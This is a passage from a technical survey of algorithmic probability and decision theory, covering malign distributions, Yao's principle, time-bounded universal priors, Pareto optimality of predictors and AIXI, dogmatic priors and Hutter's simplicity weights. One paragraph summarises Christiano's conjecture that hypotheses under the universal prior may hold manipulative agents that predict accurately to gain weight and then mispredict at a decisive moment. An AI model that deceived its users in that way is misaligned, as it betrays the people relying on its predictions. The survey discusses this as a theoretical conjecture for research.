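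The theorem doesn't give a value for the constant c. If c were 2^20, the lower bound n²/c would exceed n log n only above about 26 million items. If the program for P took 200 bits, which is more realistic, c would be about 2^200 and the crossover would come after 10^62 items. The theorem gives no useful bound for shorter lists drawn from m, though Quicksort may still be slow on them.

Li and Vitanyi argue that averages under m deserve more attention than averages under the uniform distribution, because real inputs often come from computable distributions. For any such distribution P, domination keeps m(x) above a fixed fraction of P(x), and m(x) is at most 100 times P(x) with P-probability at least 99%. In this sense m is close to P on typical outcomes, but averages can depend on rare ones. The uniform distribution is itself simple and computable, yet Quicksort takes n log n steps on average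 under it and quadratic time under m, because m gives substantial probability to lists that the uniform distribution almost never produces. Kobayashi finds it hard to imagine a real situation in which inputs come from m.

The theorem also applies to memory use, and to problems with no known fast algorithm. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Unless every NP problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, every algorithm for an NP-complete problem takes more than polynomial time on average under m. Li and Vitányi's theorem compares the average and worst performance of each algorithm, while a result Levin proved in 1986 concerns the difficulty of a problem. He showed that if some algorithm solves a certain tiling problem in polynomial time on average over uniformly distributed instances, then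 every NP-complete problem can be solved in polynomial time on average under every distribution that a computer can calculate in polynomial time.

### From running times to decisions

Li and Vitanyi consider only computing resources, but the same proof works for other costs. The following derivation applies it to Wald's game.

Suppose that for each n, nature picks a state x from the strings of n bits. The agent uses a computable rule, and a computer can calculate the rule's risk in every state exactly. No risk is negative. A program can then search for the state in which the rule does worst, just as it searched for the slowest input. It follows that

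average risk under m ≥ 2^(−k) × largest risk

where k is the complexity of the rule plus a constant that depends on the loss function but not on n.

No prior can raise the rule's average risk above its largest risk, so against this rule m is within a factor of 2^k of the worst possible prior. A prior that puts all its weight on the rule's worst state could do more harm to that rule, but it might do none to others. With m, nature comes within a factor of the worst case against every computable rule without knowing which one the agent uses, though the factor grows with the rule's complexity. Since the largest risk of any rule is at least the minimax risk, every computable rule has an average risk under m of at least 2^(−k) times the minimax risk, and in this sense m is least favourable up to that factor.

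Now suppose that a computable rule is Bayes for m, and compare it with the minimax rule:

- The Bayes rule's largest risk is at most 2^k times its average risk under m.
- Its average risk under m is at most that of the minimax rule, because a Bayes rule has the lowest average.
- The minimax rule's average risk is at most its own largest risk, which is the minimax risk.

The Bayes rule's largest risk is at most 2^k times the minimax risk. If a computable rule has at most twice the lowest possible average risk, its largest risk is at most 2^(k+1) times the minimax risk.

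This worst-case defence of a simplicity prior assumes nothing about how likely simple states are. However, it requires the Bayes rule for m to be computable, and m itself is not.

Suppose the agent chooses a string of n bits and loses 1 if nature has chosen the same string and 0 otherwise. Choosing uniformly at random is minimax, with a risk of 2^(−n) in every state. The Bayes rule for m is to choose the string with the lowest probability under m.

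| Rule | Average risk under m | Largest risk |
|---|---|---|
| Computable and not randomised | at least 2^(−k) | 1 |
| Choose uniformly at random | 2^(−n) | 2^(−n) |
| Bayes rule for m | less than 2^(−n) | 1 |

The Bayes rule has the lowest average risk, but nature can defeat it every time by choosing the same string as the agent. Its largest risk is 2^n times the minimax risk, so no constant bounds the ratio. The derivation doesn't apply because the agent's string has no short description. If a program of fixed length could find that string for every n, m would assign it a fairly high probability.

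Even for a computable Bayes rule, the guarantee may rule out nothing. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the minimax risk is 1/4, the bound is 1 when k is 2, and every rule satisfies it. The guarantee rules out more when losses can grow with n. If the minimax risk grows like n log n, for example, the largest risk of a computable Bayes rule for m can't grow like n².

The guarantee also depends on the zero point of the loss scale. If we add 10 to losses between 0 and 1, every rule is within 10% of minimax, although the agent's problem hasn't changed. An agent that cares only about differences between losses has no reason to prefer one zero point to another. Regret has a natural zero, so one could use it instead, but only if a computer can calculate the comparator's loss.

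### Yao's principle

The computer scientist Andrew Yao had connected average and worst-case cost in another way in 1977. He showed that, for a problem with finitely many inputs and algorithms, the lowest worst-case expected cost a randomised algorithm can achieve equals the average cost of the best deterministic algorithm under the hardest input distribution. This result, known as Yao's principle, is the minimax theorem from Wald's game, with the hardest distribution as the least favourable prior.

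One direction is easy to prove. The post *Can noise have power?* reproduces a debate in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that randomness never lowers the average cost under a fixed distribution of inputs. A randomised algorithm is a mixture of deterministic ones, and at least one of them does at least as well as the mixture's average. So if some distribution gives every deterministic algorithm an average cost of at least 100, every randomised algorithm has an expected cost of at least 100 on some input.

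Yao's principle gives the exact minimax cost, but each problem has its own hardest distribution. Li and Vitányi's theorem uses the same distribution for every problem, but holds only up to a constant factor that depends on the algorithm. It also compares each algorithm only with its own worst case. Quicksort's quadratic average running time under m doesn't show that sorting is hard under m, because other algorithms sort every list in about n log n steps.

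Quicksort with randomly chosen pivots also takes an expected n log n steps on every list, and therefore on average under m. By Aaronson's argument, for each n some fixed series of pivot choices does as well on average. But with any fixed series, Quicksort takes quadratic time on some list. Li and Vitányi's bound then implies that 2^k must be at least about n/log n, so the description of the fixed series gets longer without limit as n grows, and no single program can supply good choices for every n. An agent facing m may therefore gain nothing in principle from randomising, but still need to randomise if its program has to be short.

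### Other malign distributions

Peter Bro Miltersen introduced the term "malign" for distributions under which the average running time equals the worst-case time, up to a constant factor, for every algorithm in some class. The distribution m is malign for all algorithms that always halt. If m were the only such distribution, the theorem would be a strong argument for a simplicity prior with weights of exactly 2^(−K).

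Kobayashi shows that a distribution can be malign without being within a constant factor of m. Suppose each program of L bits contributes 4^(−L) to the probability of its output instead of 2^(−L). A 100-bit program then has a weight of 2^(−200), so this prior penalises length twice as heavily on a logarithmic scale. The proof that m is malign still works, because adding an instruction of h bits multiplies the weight of every program by the same factor, now 4^(−h). The resulting distribution is lower semicomputable but not within a constant factor of m. Dividing m(x) by the length of x also gives a malign distribution, since this doesn't change the relative weights of inputs of the same length.

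However, Kobayashi also finds a stronger property that singles out m. Let A be any algorithm that turns strings into other strings. Under m, the weight of a string x is at least about 2^(−K(A)) times the total weight of all the strings that A turns into x. Any lower semicomputable distribution with this property, with the same constant for every A, agrees with m within a constant factor. To see why such a distribution must give x enough weight, let A ignore its input and always print x. This algorithm turns every string into x and has complexity about K(x), so x must have at least about 2^(−K(x)) of the total weight.

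The weights 2^(−K) thus follow from a guarantee that is allowed to weaken by a factor of two for each bit in the algorithm's program. If the guarantee is allowed to weaken by a factor of four per bit, the prior based on 4^(−L) qualifies too. As with the allowances in coding, the guarantee already specifies how much the agent should care about description length.

In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano used "malign" in a different sense, arguing that the universal prior may give substantial weight to hypotheses that contain manipulative agents. A short program could describe a whole universe in which intelligent beings evolve. If those beings realised that someone was using the universal prior to make decisions, they could try to influence the decisions by controlling the output that their universe's program contributes to the prior. They might predict correctly for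 a long time to gain weight, then mispredict at a decisive moment. Solomonoff's bound on total regret doesn't rule this out, because a few wrong predictions add only a few bits of regret. Miltersen's malign distributions only have to give enough probability to each algorithm's slow inputs, and need not contain any agents. Christiano's claim is a conjecture about which hypotheses have short programs, and Li and Vitányi's theorem neither supports nor contradicts it.

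### Limits on nature's computing time

Searching for the slowest 1,000-bit input requires running the algorithm 2^1000 times. A program's length doesn't reflect its running time, so m can give a high probability to inputs that no physical process could find. The survey *Average-Case Complexity* concludes from Li and Vitányi's theorem that average-case difficulty reduces to worst-case difficulty if researchers allow every distribution, so it makes sense to study only distributions that an efficient process can calculate or sample from.

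Distributions that a computer can calculate in polynomial time are weaker adversaries. Miltersen (1991), in *The complexity of malign ensembles*, proves that none of them is malign for all polynomial-time algorithms. The diagonal argument suggests why. An algorithm that can calculate the probability of each possible beginning of a string can use that argument to build an improbable string of length n. It can then check whether its input is that string, and run n times as long as usual if it is. This multiplies the worst-case time by about n but hardly affects the average, since the string has a probability of at most about 2^(−n).

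Distributions that can be sampled quickly form a wider class. Antunes and Fortnow (2005), in *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions*, study a version of m for this class. The time-bounded universal distribution gives x a weight of 2^(−K^p(x)), where K^p(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within p steps, and p is a polynomial in the length of x. A sampler can roughly approximate this distribution by randomly choosing an output length n and a program length up to n, generating a random program of that length, and running it for a limited time. This produces a string x of length n with probability at least about 2^(−K^p(x))/n³.

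The converse is harder to prove because a string might have many long, fast programs but no short, fast one. Antunes and Fortnow show, under a hardness assumption, that for every distribution a polynomial-time process can sample, some time-bounded universal distribution dominates it up to a polynomial factor. The coding theorem rules out the corresponding problem for m, but its proof uses unlimited computing time. Antunes and Fortnow therefore assume that some problems solvable in exponential time are hard even for large circuits with certain extra powers. Such a problem yields a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random to an observer with limited computing power. The generator turns a string's many long programs into a short one.

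This leads to a worst-case characterisation of algorithms that are fast on average. Antunes and Fortnow (2009), in *Worst-Case Running Times for Average-Case Algorithms*, start from the assumption that exponential time is not infinitely often contained in subexponential space. An algorithm then runs in polynomial time on average under every efficiently samplable distribution if and only if, for every polynomial p, its running time on every input x is at most

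2^(O(K^p(x) − K(x) + log |x|))

where |x| is the length of x. The average here is in Levin's 1986 sense, which uses a root of the running time so that a few very slow inputs don't dominate. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) describes a later version of the result that needs no hardness assumption.

The difference K^p(x) − K(x) is the number of bits of description saved by allowing unlimited time. It is small for a string of zeros, which has a program that is both short and fast, and for a typical record of coin flips, which has no program much shorter than itself. The algorithm must run in polynomial time on both. It may take longer only on inputs with short descriptions that take a long time to unpack, such as "the slowest input of length 1,000". These inputs make m malign, so if nature has limited computing time, Li and Vitányi's theorem no longer holds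 in its original form. For an agent that faces only efficient processes, the result supports a prior that penalises slow programs as well as long ones.

### Unbounded utilities

Li and Vitanyi average over inputs of one length at a time. Without that restriction, every algorithm that reads its whole input would have an infinite average running time under m, even if some were far slower than others. The probability that m gives to all strings of length n is at least a constant times 1/(n log² n). An algorithm that reads its whole input takes at least n steps, so length n contributes at least a constant times 1/log² n to the average, and the sum of these terms over all n is infinite.

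An agent that maximises expected utility has the same problem. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that under a prior of this kind, a computable utility function has finite expected values if and only if it is bounded. As programs get longer, their weights shrink exponentially, but if utility is unbounded, the largest utility that a program of L bits can produce grows faster than any computable function of L. The proof constructs a series of hypotheses whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink, so the sum does not converge. This is true for every available action, because each could lead to enormous gains or losses under some of the hypotheses.

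de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to agents that act repeatedly and whose utility depends on what they perceive. If the utility function is computable and unbounded, an agent with a prior like Solomonoff's can't use expected utility to choose between policies. The prior then has no Bayes rule for this utility function, and one can't even ask whether such a rule is minimax.

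de Blanc considers several ways out, including a smaller set of hypotheses and a utility function that depends on more than the agent's perceptions. The simplest is to bound the utility function, which guarantees that every expected value exists. But if losses lie between 0 and 1, a factor of 2^k usually makes the minimax guarantee for decisions empty. The guarantee is useful mainly for problems between these extremes, in which losses are bounded for each n but can grow as n does.

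## Complete class results for predictors and agents, 2002 to 2020

Worst-case guarantees for m are often too weak to rule anything out, so a defender of simplicity might ask only that no rival beat the agent everywhere. This lower standard is called admissibility, and Wald's complete class theorem connected it to priors for a single decision. From 2002, Marcus Hutter and others applied it to agents that predict or act indefinitely, usually under the name Pareto optimality.

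### Trading losses between sources

Hutter proves that an agent is Pareto optimal if it gives a positive weight to each possible source in a countable list and always makes the prediction with the lowest expected loss under the weighted mixture. As with Wald's Bayes rules, a rival that did at least as well on every source and better on one would need a weighted average loss below the minimum. Under relative entropy or squared error, no other predictor matches the mixture on every source. Pareto optimality fails for some other measures, such as the sum of absolute differences between predicted and true probabilities, but it holds for the expected value of any bounded loss.

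Pareto optimality takes no account of amounts. Even if a rival saved a thousand bits on nearly every source and lost a thousandth of a bit more on one, the mixture would still be Pareto optimal. Hutter therefore adds a "balanced" version. If we multiply the rival's change in loss on each source by that source's weight, the sum can't be negative, because the mixture has the lowest weighted average. So if the rival accepts an extra loss of Δ on source A and its loss changes on no other source except B, then

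saving on B ≤ Δ × (weight of A / weight of B)

Suppose A is simple and has a weight of 1/2, while B is complex and has a weight of 1/1,024. A rival that accepts one extra unit of loss on A can reduce its loss on B by up to 512 units, while a rival that accepts one extra unit on B can reduce its loss on A by at most 1/512 of a unit. The apparent preference for simple sources comes from the agent's starting weights, whose ratios set these limits. An agent that swapped the two weights would have an equally valid guarantee with the limits reversed.

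Hutter points out that every mixture with positive weights is Pareto optimal, and uses a separate theorem to argue for the weights 2^(−K). If the list includes every computable sequence, every predictor is Pareto optimal over n steps, including the fair coin, which never learns, and a predictor that always gives high probability to whichever bit has appeared less often. This is because a predictor's probabilities for the strings of n bits sum to one, so another predictor that gives one string more probability must give some other string less. It then has a higher log loss on any computable sequence that begins with that other string.

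### Mixtures for any set of sources

Hutter also asked when the converse holds, meaning that every Pareto optimal strategy comes from some mixture. The answer isn't obvious for large sets of sources. *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors* (2018) cites classical results that some priors, and in a sense most, give methods that fail to converge to the truth. But Ryabko proved in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) that a suitable prior always exists if predictors are judged by their long-run average performance.

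Ryabko measures loss by the expected regret, under log loss, against the true source. The long-run loss is the limit of this regret per step as the number of steps grows, or the upper limit if the average doesn't converge. Nature must choose a source from a given set, which can be uncountable and needs no structure. For any such set and any predictor, some mixture of countably many sources from the set has a long-run loss no higher than the predictor's on every source in the set.

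Ryabko also shows a version of the theorem for finite times. For every source in the set and every n, the mixture's loss after n steps exceeds the given predictor's by at most 8 log n bits plus terms of order log log n. After a million steps, the main term is about 160 bits.

The proof uses sources chosen so that together they cover the strings to which the given predictor, ρ, assigns most of its probability. For a fixed n, the strings of n bits are grouped by the ratio of their probability under a source to their probability under ρ. Each source has its own group of strings for which this ratio is about 2^j.

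1. Choose the source whose group has the highest total probability under ρ. Then choose the source whose group adds the most probability that the earlier choices did not cover, and continue in this way.
2. The amounts added never increase, and they sum to at most one. After l choices, no source can add more than 1/l.
3. The uncovered part of any source's group therefore has a probability of at most 1/l under ρ, and at most about 2^j/l under the source itself. This is negligible once l is sufficiently larger than 2^j.
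4. For each covered string, one of the first l sources makes it about 2^j times as probable as ρ does. That source can have a weight of roughly 1/l, or about 2^(−j), so the two factors nearly cancel and the mixture gives the string almost as much probability as ρ does.

Doing this for all j and n and dividing the total weight among the resulting lists introduces a factor of about n^8, whose logarithm is the 8 log n in the bound.

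The theorem also yields a minimax predictor. There is a sequence of predictors whose worst long-run losses approach the lowest achievable level. For each one, the theorem gives a countable mixture of sources from the set that does at least as well. Mixing these mixtures produces another countable mixture of sources from the set, and its worst long-run loss is as low as possible.

### Which weights the theorem needs

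For example, suppose the set of sources consists of every binary sequence whose even-numbered bits are all zero. Nature can make any predictor lose at least one bit on each odd-numbered step, so the lowest worst-case long-run loss is half a bit per step. A predictor that treats the odd-numbered bits as fair coin tosses achieves it.

A mixture of countably many fixed sequences can achieve it too. For each length n = 2, 4, 8 and so on, there are 2^(n/2) allowed beginnings. The mixture includes one allowed sequence for each beginning and divides a fixed share of the total weight equally among them. It then gives each allowed beginning a probability of about 2^(−n/2), so the loss is n/2 bits plus a small term.

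These weights don't depend on description length. After its first n bits, each chosen sequence can continue with zeros or with odd-numbered bits that no program could print, and the long-run loss is the same either way. The general construction doesn't favour short descriptions either, because it orders sources by how much of ρ's probability they cover.

The universal mixture ξ also keeps its loss to half a bit per step here, because it dominates the computable source that generates each odd-numbered bit by a coin toss. But ξ isn't minimax for every set. If the set contains just one sequence, a typical infinite record of coin tosses, then the only mixture over the set predicts it perfectly, while ξ loses about one bit per step.

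If a set of sources is countable, every mixture with positive weights has bounded total loss on each source, so its long-run loss is zero on all of them. The set of computable sources is countable, so long-run loss can't distinguish a simplicity prior from any other positive prior on it.

The choice of weights can affect how well a predictor does on sources outside a countable list. In the earlier example of k zeros followed by ones, a predictor with weights proportional to 1/k² predicted an endless run of zeros well, but one with weights of 2^(−k) did not. A simplicity prior would behave like the 1/k² weights, since describing k takes little more than log k bits, but so would many priors that do not depend on description length.

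Ryabko also proves that no constant could replace the 8 log n. The proof uses the sequences that are zero from some point on. For any fixed n, a fair coin is minimax against them, with a loss of n bits. As n grows, a mixture over these sequences gives less and less weight to those with a one at step n or later. It must divide this weight among exponentially many beginnings, so on some sequence its loss exceeds the coin's by an amount that grows without limit, though perhaps very slowly.

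On each sequence, however, the mixture's total loss stays finite while the fair coin's keeps growing. Ryabko concludes that "being minimax optimal for each n separately may be useless". The same warning applies to the result for computable opponents, against whom the fair coin was also minimax at every fixed length.

### A game with no admissible predictor

Countable mixtures are an essentially complete class for long-run loss because, for any predictor, some countable mixture matches it on every source. Admissible rules are Bayes rules in Wald's theorem, but Ryabko's game may have no admissible predictors.

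If the lowest worst-case long-run loss is positive, then every predictor ρ has positive long-run loss on some source μ. An equal mixture of ρ and μ loses at most one bit in total on μ, so its long-run loss there is zero. On any other source, it loses at most one bit more than ρ, and this difference disappears when averaged over n steps. The mixture therefore beats ρ. In the example with zeros at even-numbered steps, the agent can keep adding badly predicted sequences to its mixture and never run out.

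If the lowest worst-case long-run loss is zero, every predictor that achieves it is admissible, and they all tie. So, depending on the set, either no predictor is admissible or all the minimax ones are. Adding a fixed number of bits doesn't change long-run loss, so the bit the agent loses by adding μ has no effect on it. That bit does matter in Hutter's theorem, which uses total loss over n steps.

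Ryabko left open whether the order of moves matters, that is, whether the game's upper and lower values can differ. The upper value is the lowest worst-case long-run loss when the agent must choose its predictor first. The lower value is the highest average long-run loss that nature can force by announcing a prior first. The two are equal in the odd-and-even example, because nature can toss a fair coin for each odd-numbered bit. Standard minimax theorems usually require some continuity, but two predictors can agree for a million steps and still have completely different long-run losses.

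No general answer seems to have appeared since 2020. *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) describes another game in which the values differ under ordinary priors. It also gives conditions under which nature has a least favourable prior whose probabilities need to add up only over finitely many events at a time. *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (2025) reviews minimax theorems for infinite series of bets, including one for finitely many outcomes under a continuity condition, but does not cover Ryabko's game.

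The answer is no if the set of sources may be non-measurable and nature may randomise only over its measurable subsets, as in Ryabko's definition. The axiom of choice implies that there is a set B of bit sequences, called a Bernstein set, such that every uncountable closed set contains a sequence in B and a sequence outside B. Every uncountable measurable (Borel) set contains an uncountable closed set, so every measurable subset of B is countable.

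If nature moves first, it can therefore spread its prior over only countably many sequences, and the mixture under that prior has a long-run loss of zero, so the lower value is zero. If the agent moves first, its predictor has, with probability one, a long-run loss of at least one bit per step on a sequence produced by a fair coin. The sequences with this loss therefore form an uncountable measurable set, and at least one of them is in B, so the upper value is one bit per step. This counterexample depends entirely on measurability, so it leaves the question open for measurable sets of sources.

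### When the true source is outside the set

In the game so far, nature had to choose a source from the agent's set. If nature can choose any source, the agent can treat the members of the set as experts and try to keep its regret relative to the best expert small. In *Things Bayes can't do*, Ryabko (2016) constructs a set of experts for which some predictor achieves this but no mixture of the experts does.

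In this example, nature picks one of the sequences of zeros and ones in which the share of ones approaches 1/3 at a certain rate. Each of these sequences has its own expert. As long as the data match the sequence, its expert assigns probability 1/3 to a one and 2/3 to a zero. After the first mismatch, the expert assigns probability 1 to every later symbol being a 2.

| Predictor | Loss per step |
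|---|---|
| The expert for nature's sequence | 0.92 bits |
| A coin that lands on one with probability 1/3 | 0.92 bits |
| Equal probability for 0, 1 and 2 | 1.58 bits |
| Any mixture of the experts, on some sequence | at least 1.84 bits |

After n steps, only experts whose sequences match the data so far give those data any probability, and each gives about 2^(−0.92n). But there are about 2^(0.92n) typical beginnings, so a prior can give the experts for an average beginning a total weight of only about 2^(−0.92n). The mixture multiplies these two numbers, which gives the data a probability of only about 2^(−1.84n). Each expert already spreads its probability over many sequences, most of which it would abandon after a mismatch, and the prior then counts the same uncertainty a second time.

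The coin avoids the second loss, although it isn't one of the experts. Ryabko mixes it with predictors for sequences that end in 2s and with a predictor that gives the three symbols equal probabilities, so that the mixture can compete with the experts on all data. Ryabko expects other ways of combining the experts, such as minimum description length, to fail as well.

This kind of failure requires uncountably many experts, so ξ still competes with every computable predictor. But the example shows that an agent can't always find a good predictor by looking for the right prior on a given set.

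Predicting data from a set of sources can be much easier than competing with those sources as experts, even for a familiar set such as the stationary sources, whose statistics don't change over time. Ryabko gives a countable mixture whose long-run loss is zero on every stationary source, and proves that no predictor can have zero long-run regret to all stationary experts on arbitrary data. For every bit sequence, some stationary expert loses only about 0.58 bits per step. A predictor with zero long-run regret would have to do as well on every sequence, but nature can always choose a sequence on which it loses at least one bit per step.

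Ryabko therefore recommends enlarging the set until it includes the true source, even if the lowest worst-case loss then becomes positive. If a statistician knows what happens after rain but nothing about other days, the enlarged set can allow any sequence on those days. A mixture over this set can achieve the minimax long-run loss. A credal set, which is a closed convex set of distributions, can also represent such partial knowledge.

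### Agents whose actions have consequences

Unlike a predictor's forecasts, an agent's actions can affect the data it sees later. Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as an ideal agent for this setting. At each step, an agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment specifies the probabilities of observations and rewards given the history, and a policy specifies which action to take after each history. AIXI mixes all lower semicomputable environments, typically with weights of 2^(−K), and chooses a policy with the highest expected total reward, discounting later rewards so that the total is finite. A policy's value is its expected total, scaled so that the highest possible value is 1.

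Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal if the set of environments includes all computable ones.

Leike and Hutter show that, for any policy π, no rival policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one. A rival that does better than π in some environment must take a different action from π after some history that both could produce. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" for π that reproduces the observations and rewards in that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is the one π takes and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than π in this environment. The environment is computable even if π isn't, because its program only has to store a finite history and one action.

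The result for agents doesn't depend on any special loss, because the environment can reward a particular action directly. Even a policy of doing nothing is Pareto optimal. The corresponding result for predictors came from the fact that probabilities sum to one.

Balanced Pareto optimality is stricter, since it requires the highest possible value averaged over a given prior. In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed this average, with universal weights, as a measure of intelligence. AIXI gets the highest score by definition if it uses the same weights as the measure. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if its weights come from a different universal computer. Any computable policy can also score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the measure's universal weights are chosen to suit it.

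### A prior that enforces a policy

These results rely on what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior. Let π be any computable policy, and let ξ now be an ordinary universal mixture of environments. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new prior is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

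where ε is a small positive number. The mixture ξ′ is still universal, because it contains ξ and therefore gives every lower semicomputable environment a positive weight.

If ε = 1/1,000, the agent starts out about 99.9% sure that deviating from π would lead to hell. While it follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations and rewards, so nothing it sees can change their relative weights. Even if deviating would earn the highest possible reward forever under ξ, the expected value of deviating would be less than 0.001. As long as following π is worth more than 0.001, π's action is the only optimal one, so the agent never deviates and never discovers whether hell exists.

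Such a change of prior would do a predictor almost no harm. The mixture ξ′ gives every outcome at least 1/2,000 of the probability that ξ does, so it would add at most about 11 bits to the total log loss. But the same change can determine every action AIXI takes in a long life. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. AIXI with the dogmatic prior follows π and earns an average of 1/3 per bit, less than the 1/2 it would earn by guessing at random. An agent that cared only about the next reward would predict well. Leike and Hutter write that such an agent is "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it".

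For an agent with a finite lifetime, the construction works for every policy, including uncomputable ones, because a program can store the policy's actions for all the histories that matter. Every policy therefore has a universal prior that makes its actions the only optimal ones along the histories it can produce. The link between admissible rules and priors still exists, but it is useless for choosing a policy, since every policy is admissible and optimal for some universal prior.

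Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior, under which all policies have equal value for an agent that lives for m steps. The first m bits of each program on the new universal computer serve as a mask. When the agent has two actions, the computer flips the agent's action at each step if the corresponding bit of the mask is 1. Since the mask is random, the agent's choices don't affect the probabilities of what it will see. This prior requires a computer whose shortest program is longer than m bits, so it looks artificial when m is large. The dogmatic prior is harder to dismiss as artificial, because with ε = 1/1,000 its computer needs only about ten extra bits to imitate the original one.

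One could avoid such priors by requiring a natural universal computer, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of one. In 2010, Markus Müller considered the probability that one computer simulates another, based on the length of the program required, and looked for a stable distribution over computers, but none exists. Another option is to allow only computers that can imitate a reference computer, and be imitated by it, using short programs, but someone must then choose the reference computer.

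### Exploration and worst cases

AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy still converges to the true value while AIXI follows that policy, but AIXI may never learn what other policies would earn. Because it discounts later rewards, it has to start exploiting what it knows before it has explored enough to overcome a bad prior.

One response is to add exploration, as in BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore defined in 2013 and that Leike and Hutter discuss. Averaged over time, the gap between its policy's value and the optimal value approaches zero in every computable environment, whichever universal computer supplies the prior. AIXI doesn't have this property, and no agent can make the gap itself, rather than its average, approach zero in every computable environment. But BayesExp's guarantee compares the agent's policy with the best policy from its current situation, so an agent can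 satisfy it by falling into a trap where every policy earns nothing. To meet it, BayesExp must also explore even when it expects exploration to be extremely dangerous or to lose a great deal of reward.

The maximin criterion doesn't help in choosing a prior here, because some computable environment gives a reward of 0 forever whatever the agent does, so every policy has the same worst-case value. Minimising worst-case regret, measured against an agent that knows the environment, helps little more. Suppose the agent has two actions, lives for 10,000 steps and counts all rewards equally. An environment can give no reward while the agent enters a password of ten actions, then a reward of 1 at every later step if the password is correct and 0 if it is wrong. There are 1,024 possible passwords, so any policy, even a randomised one, has some password that it enters with probability at most 1/1,024.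 If that password is the correct one, the policy's regret is at least 99.8% of the highest possible total reward. The worst-case regrets of all policies therefore differ by at most 0.2% of that total.

These difficulties depend on irreversible mistakes. In ergodic Markov decision processes, the agent can recover from any mistake. Leike and Hutter note that if the agent also becomes increasingly patient, the value of the Bayes-optimal policy converges to the optimal value, even under a prior that would be dogmatic elsewhere. A simplicity prior may still help such an agent learn sooner, but it has no long-run advantage over other priors that give positive weight to every environment in the class.

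## Optimal simplicity weights and the charge of circularity, 2003 to 2026

Every prior that gives each hypothesis a positive weight is Pareto optimal for prediction, so Hutter needed a different argument for the weights 2^(−K). His 2003 paper on universal prediction proves that these weights give the best guarantees among all weightings that have short programs. Critics have replied that this argument is circular because it assumes the preference for simplicity it is meant to justify.

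### Hutter's theorem on weights

A mixture's regret against source ν is at most log(1/w_ν) bits, a bound that shrinks as the weight w_ν grows. Hutter's bounds for losses other than log loss also shrink as w_ν grows. Giving every source a large weight would therefore tighten all of these bounds, but the weights can't sum to more than one.

Hutter takes the sources to be all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, and compares the weights 2^(−K(ν)) with those of any rival weighting v. The rival must also be lower semicomputable, and its program must be no longer than some fixed limit of B bits. Then for every such rival and every source,

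K(ν) ≤ log(1/v_ν) + B + constant

The left side is the guarantee under the simplicity weights, and log(1/v_ν) is the guarantee under the rival's. So the simplicity weights' guarantee is at most a constant number of bits worse than any rival's, whatever the source.

The proof uses the coding theorem. Given the B-bit program for v, a computer can assign a name of about L bits to any source with a weight of 2^(−L). The program for v and this name together identify the source, so the source has a program of at most about B + L bits. For example, if a rival with a 50-bit program gives a source a weight of 1/1,024, that source has a program of at most about 60 bits, plus a constant. The rival then guarantees a regret of at most 10 bits on that source, while the simplicity weights guarantee at most about 60.

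Many other weightings fail this test. Suppose an agent lists the sources' programs in a computable order and gives the kth a weight of 1/(k(k+1)). Its guarantee for source number 2^1000 is about 2,000 bits. A rival with a short program could give source number 2^j a weight of 1/(j(j+1)) for every j, and its guarantee for the same source would be about 20 bits. The gap between the two guarantees grows without limit as j increases.

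The theorem therefore has a minimax reading, in which nature picks both the source and the rival. The weights 2^(−K) keep the worst-case gap finite. If B is large enough to admit these weights as a rival, any other weights that keep the gap finite must be at least a fixed fraction of 2^(−K) everywhere. The best simple rival determines how much regret is permitted on each source. In the earlier allowance argument, someone had to choose that amount, and a suitable choice could make any prior optimal.

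The theorem needs its limit on the length of a rival prior's program. The prior that gives half its weight to one complicated million-bit program guarantees a regret of at most one bit against that source, while the simplicity weights guarantee only about a million bits. The theorem does not cover this prior, because the prior's own program must contain the million-bit program and so exceeds any modest limit. Raising the limit to a million bits would admit the prior, but would also raise the constant in the theorem to about a million bits.

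Hutter acknowledges the circularity, calling the result "more of a bootstrap argument". Occam's razor already motivated the restriction to lower semicomputable sources, and the rival weightings must also be simple. He still considers it a gain that the specific weights 2^(−K) were derived rather than assumed.

Hutter also notes that other weights can predict just as well. The universal mixture ξ is lower semicomputable, so it is one of the sources it mixes. An agent could give ξ a weight of 1/2 and divide the other half among the remaining sources in any way, even giving a million-bit program more weight than a ten-bit one. Its predictor would still give every string at least half the probability that ξ does, so it would lose at most one bit more than ξ on any data. The theorem ranks weights by the guarantees that follow directly from them, and these can be much worse than the predictor's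 actual performance.

### Simplicity or computability

The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity contributes anything to the success of Solomonoff's predictor. His *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) reconstructs an argument that many writers suggest. Predictors based on a universal machine favour data with short descriptions, and they converge to the truth whenever the source is effective (lower semicomputable). A preference for short descriptions therefore leads to the truth in essentially every case.

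Sterkenburg's objection relies on a representation theorem that Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Hutter published in 2013. The theorem states that two sets of predictors are identical. The first contains every predictor that results from feeding fair coin tosses to some universal machine. The second contains every mixture that assigns positive, effective weights to all the effective sources.

One direction follows from how a universal machine works. It reads a code for another machine and then simulates that machine, so its output is a mixture in which each source's weight is the probability that the coin tosses produce one of its codes. For the other direction, one starts with the weights and designs a universal machine whose codes have those probabilities.

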